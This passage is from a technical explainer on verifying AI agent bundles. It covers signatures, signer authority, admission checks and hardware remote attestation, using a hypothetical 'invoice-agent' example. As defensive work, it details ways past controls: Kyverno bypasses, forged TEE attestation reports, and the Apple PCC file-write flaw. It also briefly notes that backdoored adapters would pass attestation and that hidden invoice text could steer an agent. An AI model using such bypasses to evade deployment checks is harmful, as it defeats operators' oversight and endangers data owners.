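That is 128 bits, enough to make an accidental match between two signers extremely unlikely. The calculation includes the provider, so the same e-mail address confirmed by a different provider produces a different name.

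An allowlist names the signers that count, in three classes: NVIDIA's own workflows, partners and community members. It identifies partners and community members only by the shortened digest, which keeps their e-mail addresses out of the list, though the pointer file and Sigstore's public log still contain them. If a signature is valid but the signer is not listed, AICR keeps the results but marks them as "reported only" and does not count them as corroboration, since the signer lacks authority for that purpose. Keeping them seems right, because an unknown company's report that a recipe fails on some hardware may still be worth investigating.

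Accepted results feed a public dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Corroboration Dashboard*, a signer's old results do not weaken its latest ones, and a stricter view excludes results from a different AICR release. Neither rule establishes that two signers are independent. One company with two accounts would get two directory names, so the maintainers who approve entries have to notice that both accounts belong to the same company.

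AICR checks a contribution twice, and only the second check involves cryptography. Suppose a contributor writes a pointer file that falsely names a listed partner as the signer, and saves it in the partner's directory:

- Before merging (accepting the file into the repository), an automated check recomputes the directory name from the signer that the file declares. The name matches and the partner is on the list, so the check passes.
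- After merging, at a stage called ingest, the software verifies the signature and compares its certificate with the declared signer. They differ, so the file fails and its results never count.

NVIDIA's *Evidence Ingest (GP2)* describes ingest as the step that prepares evidence for the dashboard. The signature check therefore protects the dashboard, but not someone who reads the pointer files directly from the repository. The earlier edition of NVIDIA's guide described signature verification as a separate step that produced only warnings at the time.

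Human reviewers decide who is added to the allowlist. A new contributor adds their own entry in the same proposed change as their first evidence, so a maintainer who checks the test results closely but skims the rest could accidentally give that contributor lasting authority.

### Signed agent cards

Red Hat applies similar checks to a much smaller object, the agent card, which is a document that describes an AI agent and its claimed skills to other agents. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes Rossoctl, an open-source project that manages agents on Kubernetes. Rossoctl already checked the identity of the running program that serves a card. That check would not have detected an intruder replacing the card in the cluster's storage, because the program itself was still genuine.

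The project therefore made its build workflow sign the card through Sigstore, together with the source repository and the exact version of the code. When Rossoctl reads the card, it verifies the signature, compares the signer with an expected repository and workflow, and confirms the entry in the transparency log. Checking signer authority is thus a standard step, rather than optional as in AICR. Administrators can change the expected signer for an individual card. Only they should be able to do this, since anyone who could edit both the card and its expected signer could approve their own work.

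Red Hat recommends starting in audit mode, in which Rossoctl records failures without blocking anything. Once a team turns on enforcement, a card with a failed signature never becomes active, but an unsigned card still becomes active so that teams can adopt signing gradually. As with AICR's default, an intruder who can replace the card in storage can therefore substitute an unsigned one without forging a signature. A simple remedy would be to record which agents have started signing and treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure.

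On content validity, Red Hat acknowledges that neither check shows whether an agent has the skills listed on its card, and leaves that to a separate project.

### Who enforces the result

A verdict protects the cluster only if something acts on it. NVIDIA calls a check advisory if it runs in the deployment pipeline, because an administrator with access to the cluster can install a bundle without using the pipeline. A check is binding if the cluster itself blocks the installation.

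With some deployment tools, the cluster fetches its own updates. For these, NVIDIA suggests that the pipeline run `aicr verify` and then sign the result with the operator's identity, and that the cluster accept only updates with that signature. The cluster doesn't check AICR's attestations itself but relies on the pipeline to have done so, so an intruder who takes over the pipeline can approve anything, as the attackers did at TanStack.

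For container images, NVIDIA tested rules for Kyverno, a program that can refuse containers as they are about to start. The tests turned up several ways past a correctly written signature rule:

- An image address with an explicit port number (`ghcr.io:443` in place of `ghcr.io`) did not match the rule, so Kyverno admitted the image unchecked.
- Rules for a pod's containers did not cover images that it mounts only as storage.
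- After a shutdown, Kyverno took about 16 seconds to resume checking. An unsigned image got in during that time, while the rule's status still showed it as working.

The rules also have to name the right signer. NVIDIA signs its images with a shared workflow that any GitHub repository can call. The main identity in the certificate is the same whoever calls it, so a rule also has to check the calling repository. Kyverno's newer rules can do this, but Sigstore's own admission software cannot.

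### An admission procedure with separate answers

AICR and Rossoctl both have trouble with missing evidence, and AICR's levels combine the answers to several questions in one word. A procedure for deciding whether to admit a bundle can avoid both problems by reporting signature validity (V), signer authority (A) and content validity (C) separately, each as "pass", "fail" or "not checked". The operator's policy, stored outside the bundle, lists the accepted signers and the content requirements.

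```
admit(reference, purpose, policy):

  # Fix what will run
  plan = private copy of the bundle
         + exact container image and base model, by digest
         + launch settings
  if any part is unreachable:
      return V = A = C = NOT CHECKED, decision = HOLD

  # V: signature validity
  if there is no signed manifest:               V = NOT CHECKED
  else if there is no up-to-date trust root:    V = NOT CHECKED
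  else if the signature does not verify:        V = FAIL
  else if the files differ from the manifest:   V = FAIL
  else:                                         V = PASS

  # A: signer authority
  if V is not PASS:                             A = NOT CHECKED
  else if policy needs a signing time
          and there is no trustworthy one:      A = NOT CHECKED
  else if policy allows this signer, for this
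          bundle, purpose and time:             A = PASS
  else:                                         A = FAIL

  # C: content validity
  results = check(r, plan) for each requirement r in policy
  if any result is FAIL:                        C = FAIL
  else if any is NOT CHECKED, or none exist:    C = NOT CHECKED
  else:                                         C = PASS

  # Decision
  if V, A or C is FAIL:                         decision = REJECT
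  else if V, A or C is NOT CHECKED:             decision = HOLD
  else:                                         decision = ADMIT digest(plan)
  return V, A, C, decision

check(r, plan):
  if software can test r directly:              return its result
  if the attestation store is unreachable:      return NOT CHECKED
  evidence = attestations about r that match the digests in plan
             and have valid signatures from signers allowed for r
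  if evidence is empty:                         return NOT CHECKED
  if all the evidence meets r:                  return PASS
  else:                                         return FAIL
```

"The files differ" includes extra files, as in AICR's inventory, and "signer" includes the identity provider. The signing-time condition matters for bundles that AICR signs without a transparency log for use on isolated networks, because those bundles carry no trustworthy date.

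The plan includes launch settings because a publisher's signature cannot cover choices the operator makes later. Requirements can then apply to the whole plan. For instance, a rule about the driver version would apply to the version the administrator typed as well as the one in the bundle.

In `check`, the verifier ignores attestations from signers who are not allowed to make the claim. NVIDIA points out that anyone who can upload to a registry can attach another document of the same type to an image. If a bad attestation from a stranger counted as a failure, the stranger could block any release. However, the procedure rejects the bundle if the signature on its own manifest is invalid, as AICR does in effect by ranking it lowest.

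### invoice-agent with one attestation missing

Suppose the operator's policy for invoice-agent accepts only the accounting firm's release team as the signer for production use, and has two requirements for content:

- The permission file allows the agent only to read purchase orders and draft payments.
- A named testing laboratory has attested that the agent matches at least 95% of invoices in the operator's test set, with this adapter, base model and system prompt.

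The firm publishes a new release under the tag invoice-agent:stable. The verifier copies the bundle, whose root hash is e5b7, and finds that the signature verifies and the four files match the manifest, so V passes. The certificate names the release team and the firm's sign-on service, and the log entry falls within the period of the team's permission, so A passes. Software reads the permission file and finds only the two allowed functions. But the store has no attestation from the laboratory for adapter 9c1e.

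C is therefore "not checked", and the decision is to hold, so the operator keeps the previous release running and asks the laboratory for a test. A procedure that returned one overall level would have to either pass the bundle based on its signatures or fail it even though nobody has found anything wrong.

Small changes in what the verifier finds lead to different results:

| What the verifier finds | V | A | C | Decision |
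|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attestation from the laboratory | Pass | Pass | Not checked | Hold |
| An attestation for last month's adapter only | Pass | Pass | Not checked | Hold |
| The attestation store is unreachable | Pass | Pass | Not checked | Hold |
| An attestation with a score of 91% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Reject |
| A good test result, but no signature from the firm | Not checked | Not checked | Pass | Hold |
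| A good test result, but a stranger's signature | Pass | Fail | Pass | Reject |

The software should report the reason for each hold, because the remedies differ. If a store is unreachable, the remedy is to try again in a few minutes. If a test is missing, somebody has to run it. In the fifth row, the publisher always signs but the signature is missing, so somebody should call the publisher. By default, AICR would let a comparable unsigned bundle through, and Rossoctl would activate an unsigned card.

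If the operator holds a bundle whenever its attestations are unavailable, an attacker who can delete attestations or cut off the store can delay an urgent security fix. In NVIDIA's tests, a registry outage made Kyverno refuse every container covered by the rules, including one that it had verified minutes earlier. Keeping copies of the attestations beside the bundle reduces dependence on the store, and AICR's attestations already contain what a verifier needs to check them offline. In an emergency, the operator could let a named person approve a held bundle for a few days. The record should then show an exception and leave C as "not checked", so that nobody later mistakes the approval for a test result.

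Publishers can also help verifiers by stating explicitly when they have nothing to report. NVIDIA attaches to every AICR image a signed list of the vulnerability findings it has examined and dismissed, even when the list is empty. An empty list lets a verifier distinguish "no findings dismissed" from a missing document, but it does not mean that the image is free of vulnerabilities.

Once the laboratory's attestation arrives with a score of 96%, the procedure admits the plan's digest. The operator then starts the plan with that digest and doesn't look up the tag again, because the registry may have moved invoice-agent:stable to another release during the test. Kyverno can likewise replace each container image's tag with the digest it verified. The operator now knows which bundle the machine was told to start, but showing someone elsewhere that it is running requires evidence from the hardware.

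## How can a remote party tell that the approved bundle is the one running?

Suppose a bookkeeping company operates invoice-agent on a rented cloud server, and a hospital must decide whether to send its suppliers' invoices there. The company can show the hospital the accounting firm's signature, the log entry and the laboratory's score, but all of these concern stored files. The server could keep the signed folder on one disk and load an altered copy from another, and every check on the signed folder would still pass.

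Calimero Network warns operators that a release signature does not show whether a running machine loaded the signed files, or whether anyone tampered with the machine after deployment. It tells them to check the release and also get a report from the running machine.

To learn which software the server is running, the hospital needs a report from hardware that the software cannot alter, because an intruder who controls the software can make it return the right digest. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server, encrypt its memory and sign a report of what it loaded. Vendors call the protected area a trusted execution environment and the general approach confidential computing. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the approach is appealing because one company can run the chip, another can secure it, and a third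 can control the data.

### Who does what

Remote attestation is the procedure for obtaining and checking such a report. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, define it through roles that apply to any kind of hardware:

| Role | Task | For invoice-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report, called evidence | The protected virtual machine on the rented server |
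| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference-value provider | Publishes the measurements to expect | The accounting firm for the bundle, and others for the firmware and operating system |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result | A checking service that the hospital has chosen |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital |

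One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a hospital with enough expertise could run its own verifier. But the operator should not supply both the server and the reference values, because a match would show only that the operator was consistent. A common file format for reference values is still a draft, listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

### Measuring what a machine loads

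A measurement is usually a component's digest, which the machine computes just before the component starts. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the operating system's core. A hostile kernel cannot remove its own digest, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran.

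The processor keeps measurements in registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, by this rule:

new = H(old || measurement)

The symbol || joins two strings of bytes. In the virtual machines that Calimero Network uses, H is SHA-384, a hash function in the same family as SHA-256 but with a longer output, and the starting value is 48 zero bytes.

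We can work the rule by hand if we replace H with a toy function that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The machine loads invoice-agent's container image (measurement 41), the base model (17), the adapter (68), the system prompt (25) and the permission file (90), in that order. The register starts at 00, and the container image changes it to 41. The base model gives 7 × 41 + 17 = 304, so the register then holds 04. The adapter changes it to 96, the system prompt to 97 and the permission file to 69.

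| What the machine loads | Final value |
|---|---|
| The approved five components, in order | 69 |
| The same five, with an edited prompt that measures 26 | 76 |
| The same five, with the permission file before the prompt | 59 |
| The first four, without the permission file | 97 |
| The approved five, then an extra prompt file that measures 33 | 16 |

A verifier that expects 69 rejects the other four. The last row is like system_prompt.local.txt, the unsigned file that passed because the check ignored unlisted files. Here, such a file changes the result, as long as the machine measures everything it loads.

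The toy function is easy to defeat. An intruder who had edited the prompt could load one more file that measures 37, which would bring the register back to 69, since 7 × 76 + 37 = 569. With SHA-384, finding such a file is infeasible.

The final value doesn't show which component differed, so many machines also send a log of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the rule to the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value and then examines each entry. The log also helps when a machine starts several programs in an unpredictable order.

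The machine has to measure the bytes it loads, so it has to hash the container image itself, not image.txt. If a loader copied digests from the signed manifest into the register without hashing the files, the register would record only what should have loaded.

### One exchange, step by step

The hospital's check could go like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
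2. Software in the protected virtual machine creates a key pair for the encrypted connection. It gives the processor a short value computed from the nonce, the new public key and the bundle's digest.
3. The processor puts this value in a report with the current contents of the registers. It signs the report with its attestation key, a private key that should never leave the protected hardware.
4. The server returns the report with the chip maker's certificate for that key.
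5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It compares the registers with the reference values and checks that the processor's own firmware is up to date.
6. The verifier sends the hospital a result. If the hospital's policy accepts it, the hospital encrypts its invoices so that only the holder of the attested connection key can read them.

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good report on Monday, change the software and send Monday's report on Tuesday. The nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but not when the machine took the measurements. If a server started in March, a report it signs in October can still contain the measurements from March.

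Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can also change immediately after it signs, so a freshness check can only narrow the gap. A trustworthy timestamp could replace the nonce, but many protected environments have no clock of their own.

In that architecture, the relying party assumes that a machine does not comply until it has an acceptable result. If the verifier is unreachable, the hospital should therefore withhold its invoices, which corresponds to "hold" in the admission procedure. The server's report reveals exact software versions, which would help an attacker choose a method, so the server should send reports only to verifiers that its operator trusts.

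The result can also control access to a secret. Calimero Network runs a key service that gives a machine its key only if five registers and the firmware's status all match a policy. Birkholz and colleagues describe something similar for models, where a manufacturer releases a decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. The accounting firm could encrypt its adapter and release the key under the same condition. A server with altered software could not then load the adapter.

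### Tying the report to the bundle and the connection

A genuine, fresh report can still come from a different machine than the one the hospital is connected to. Suppose a dishonest employee of the cloud company runs the approved bundle on one server and an altered copy on another. The hospital connects to the server running the altered copy, which forwards the nonce to the approved server and returns that server's report. The signature verifies and the registers match, so the hospital might send its invoices to the server running the altered copy.

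The value from step 2 prevents this. One way to compute it is

H(nonce || connection public key || bundle digest)

with each part in a fixed-length form. The verifier recomputes the value from its own nonce, the key that the connection is using and the digest it expects. If the altered server presents its own connection key, the value does not match. If it presents the approved server's public key instead, it lacks the private key and cannot read what the hospital sends. Calimero Network does something similar by combining the nonce with the identifier that a machine uses on its network.

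The processor signs this value without checking whether it is true. Dishonest software could supply the approved bundle's digest while running something else, so the verifier can believe the digest only if the registers show that approved software supplied it. It is safer to record the bundle in a register before the bundle starts, because software that runs later cannot undo the entry.

Calimero Network's key service includes the digest of its deployment file in its report. That file identifies the container image by tag, so a matching file digest does not identify the exact software unless the file also gives the image's digest.

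If a server has a GPU, the verifier also has to establish that the processor's report and the GPU's report came from the same machine. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several parts that report separately a composite device. One part collects the reports and sends them to the verifier.

### What loads after the report

The operator may want to replace invoice-agent's adapter every month without restarting the server. If the machine takes measurements only at startup and last started in March, its October report will still describe the March adapter.

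The loader can extend a register before each later load. The old report then no longer describes the machine, so the hospital has to request a new report and obtain a new reference value. Alternatively, the machine can start with a measured loader that accepts only adapters signed by the accounting firm's release team. The register then stays the same after each update, so the hospital can keep the same reference value, but it learns only that the team signed the adapter, which would also be true of the faulty release.

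The registers don't cover tools on other machines. If invoice-agent looks up bank accounts on a separate tool server, that server needs its own report. The invoices aren't measured either, although text hidden in one could influence the agent as much as a line in the system prompt. If an intruder exploits a bug to change what a running program does in memory, the register will still hold the digest of the program as it was loaded.

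### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built a large system on these principles to process requests from its phones and computers. Some requests need larger models than a device can run, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. According to Apple's launch description, as quoted on the German technology site ComputerBase, the device encrypts the key to each request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public transparency log can decrypt it.

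The user's device is therefore both verifier and relying party, and Apple publishes the reference values. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases, check the log and download the matching programs. Users still have to trust Apple for a great deal, including the device software that makes the comparison. The log makes it harder for Apple, or someone who has broken into Apple, to run a special release for a few users without leaving public evidence.

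Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple is expanding the system to Google's data centres. The servers there combine Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as its Blackwell generation with confidential computing. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google does not choose the reference values for the machines it hosts. In June, Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

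Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires the system to protect everything from firmware to application code and make it open to inspection. Other operators have less control over firmware. Calimero Network notes that a cloud provider's firmware update can make a running machine's measurement differ from the published reference value. Operators must then confirm that the update is legitimate before they prepare a new release or add the new value to their policy. If an operator copied the observed value into the policy without checking, the comparison would pass for whatever was running.

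Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Drinor Selmanaj, July 2026) describes a gap in Apple's measurements that let an attacker with a privileged position on the network write files to a server while it was starting. Apple paid a $150,000 reward for the discovery. (This Sentry is a security firm, not the GPU hashing system from Gan and Ghodsi.)

According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), Selmanaj used the flaw to add a settings file that sent some of the server's logs to him. The logs included each request's timing and token count, but he did not show that he could read the requests themselves. The altered server and a clean one matched in every attestation field he could inspect. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* explains that attestation covered the installed software but not files added outside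 the normal installation.

In its launch description, Apple promised that attestation would include all code on a server. A settings file isn't code, so Apple could have kept that promise even if an unattested one made the server send its logs to an outside party. A signature that covers weights but not configuration files has the same weakness.

The experiment does not show that a production server would have produced the same report, because Selmanaj worked in Apple's virtual research environment, whose startup process and kernel differ from those on real servers. The Space Lab found no report of a production server being compromised, and Apple has since fixed the flaw.

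### Testing the hardware report

A hardware report is a signed statement, so the tests for signature validity (V), signer authority (A) and content validity (C) apply to it too. V passes if the signature verifies under the chip's attestation key and covers the whole report, including the registers and the value that contains the nonce.

For A, the hospital needs to know whether this chip is entitled to report on the server that will process its invoices. The chip maker's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, but not who has the chip or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. If the company checked only that a laptop was healthy and came from the right manufacturer, it would also admit other people's laptops. The hospital similarly needs a list of the operator's or the data centre's chips.

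Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system. It has also commissioned an outside audit of its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. The hardware alone could not supply either kind of evidence.

The right software also depends on the purpose. Calimero Network publishes reference values for both a locked version of its machine image and a debug version that permits remote login. A genuine chip running the debug version will produce a genuine report, so a production policy has to exclude the debug values.

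Each version writes a digest of its name to a register during startup so that the versions can be told apart. The names are public, so a hostile image could write the digest of the locked version's name. Calimero Network's key service therefore also checks the registers that cover the image, firmware, kernel and application.

An attestation report has content validity only if it is true. The bundle's content validity is a separate question, because an accurate report may describe software that behaves badly.

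### When the attestation key gets out

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that produced false reports with valid signatures. The researchers recovered key material from a fully updated Intel server and used it to sign reports about software that had no hardware protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

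V passes for such a report because the chip maker certified the key, and C fails because the report is false. The result for A depends on the policy. If the hospital accepts any up-to-date Intel chip, an attacker who steals a key from one machine can use it to sign false reports for servers anywhere. The hospital's protection therefore depends on the physical security of the least protected chip its verifier accepts.

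The attack required physical access to the server's memory and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is a different kind of key from the one AMD uses for attestation.

They also ran GPU work without protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from another computer. This can happen when nothing forces the processor's report and the GPU's report to come from the same machine.

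Two other attacks disclosed in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access and affected an older generation of Intel server processors. Intel acknowledged that both could be used against attestation keys.

Intel and AMD treat these physical attacks as out of scope rather than as failures of their products. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors.

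The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's owner and worries about hackers or other tenants. It offers little reassurance to a customer who bought the protection to avoid trusting the owner, because the owner can open the server. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects were in the second situation, since some let anyone join with a machine at home.

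The main remedy is a stricter version of A. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their platform certificates. If the hospital's verifier accepted only the chips on such a list, it would reject a key from a second-hand server elsewhere.

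Apple adds a second barrier by basing attestation for components that could leak user data on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising one vendor would not be enough to break the chain. This holds if the reports must come from the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA report from another machine. Apple's hardware ledger could help rule out that combination.

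Physical security does not stop every attack on attestation. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software-only method of forging attestation reports on AMD processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the method worked every time and required control of the host but no physical access. A locked building would not protect the hospital if the cloud company were dishonest or an intruder had taken over its management software. Once the vendor has a fix for a flaw like this, the verifier has to reject processors that lack it.

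### A true report about faulty software

Birkholz and colleagues describe attested machines as being in a good state "(for some value of 'good')". The reference values determine what counts as good, and they usually just identify software that somebody has approved.

The faulty invoice-agent would therefore pass, because the accounting firm would have calculated the reference values from the same permission file that lets the agent release payments. The rented server loads the release exactly as published, the chip is genuine and on the hospital's list, the nonce is fresh, and every register matches. The hospital sends an invoice, and the agent pays it without anyone's approval. An adapter with a backdoor would also pass, because the machine would measure the backdoored weights accurately.

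The report still lets the hospital check that the server is running the adapter, base model and system prompt that the laboratory tested, instead of relying on the operator's word. The hospital compares the digests in the laboratory's attestation with the measurements from the server. If they match, it knows that the laboratory's 96% score belongs to the system it is using. An evaluation run in protected hardware can supply the digests directly.

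Protected hardware can also make bad behaviour harder to notice. Encryption prevents the cloud company's staff from looking inside the virtual machine when something seems wrong. The operator therefore has to build any logging into the approved software, and decide who may read the logs, before the server starts.

When somebody discovers a fault in invoice-agent, the hospital's verifier has to remove the faulty release from its accepted reference values. Until it does, reports from servers still running that release will match those values, even after the firm publishes a fix. The hospital then has to request new reports, because a connection it approved earlier may still lead to the old release.
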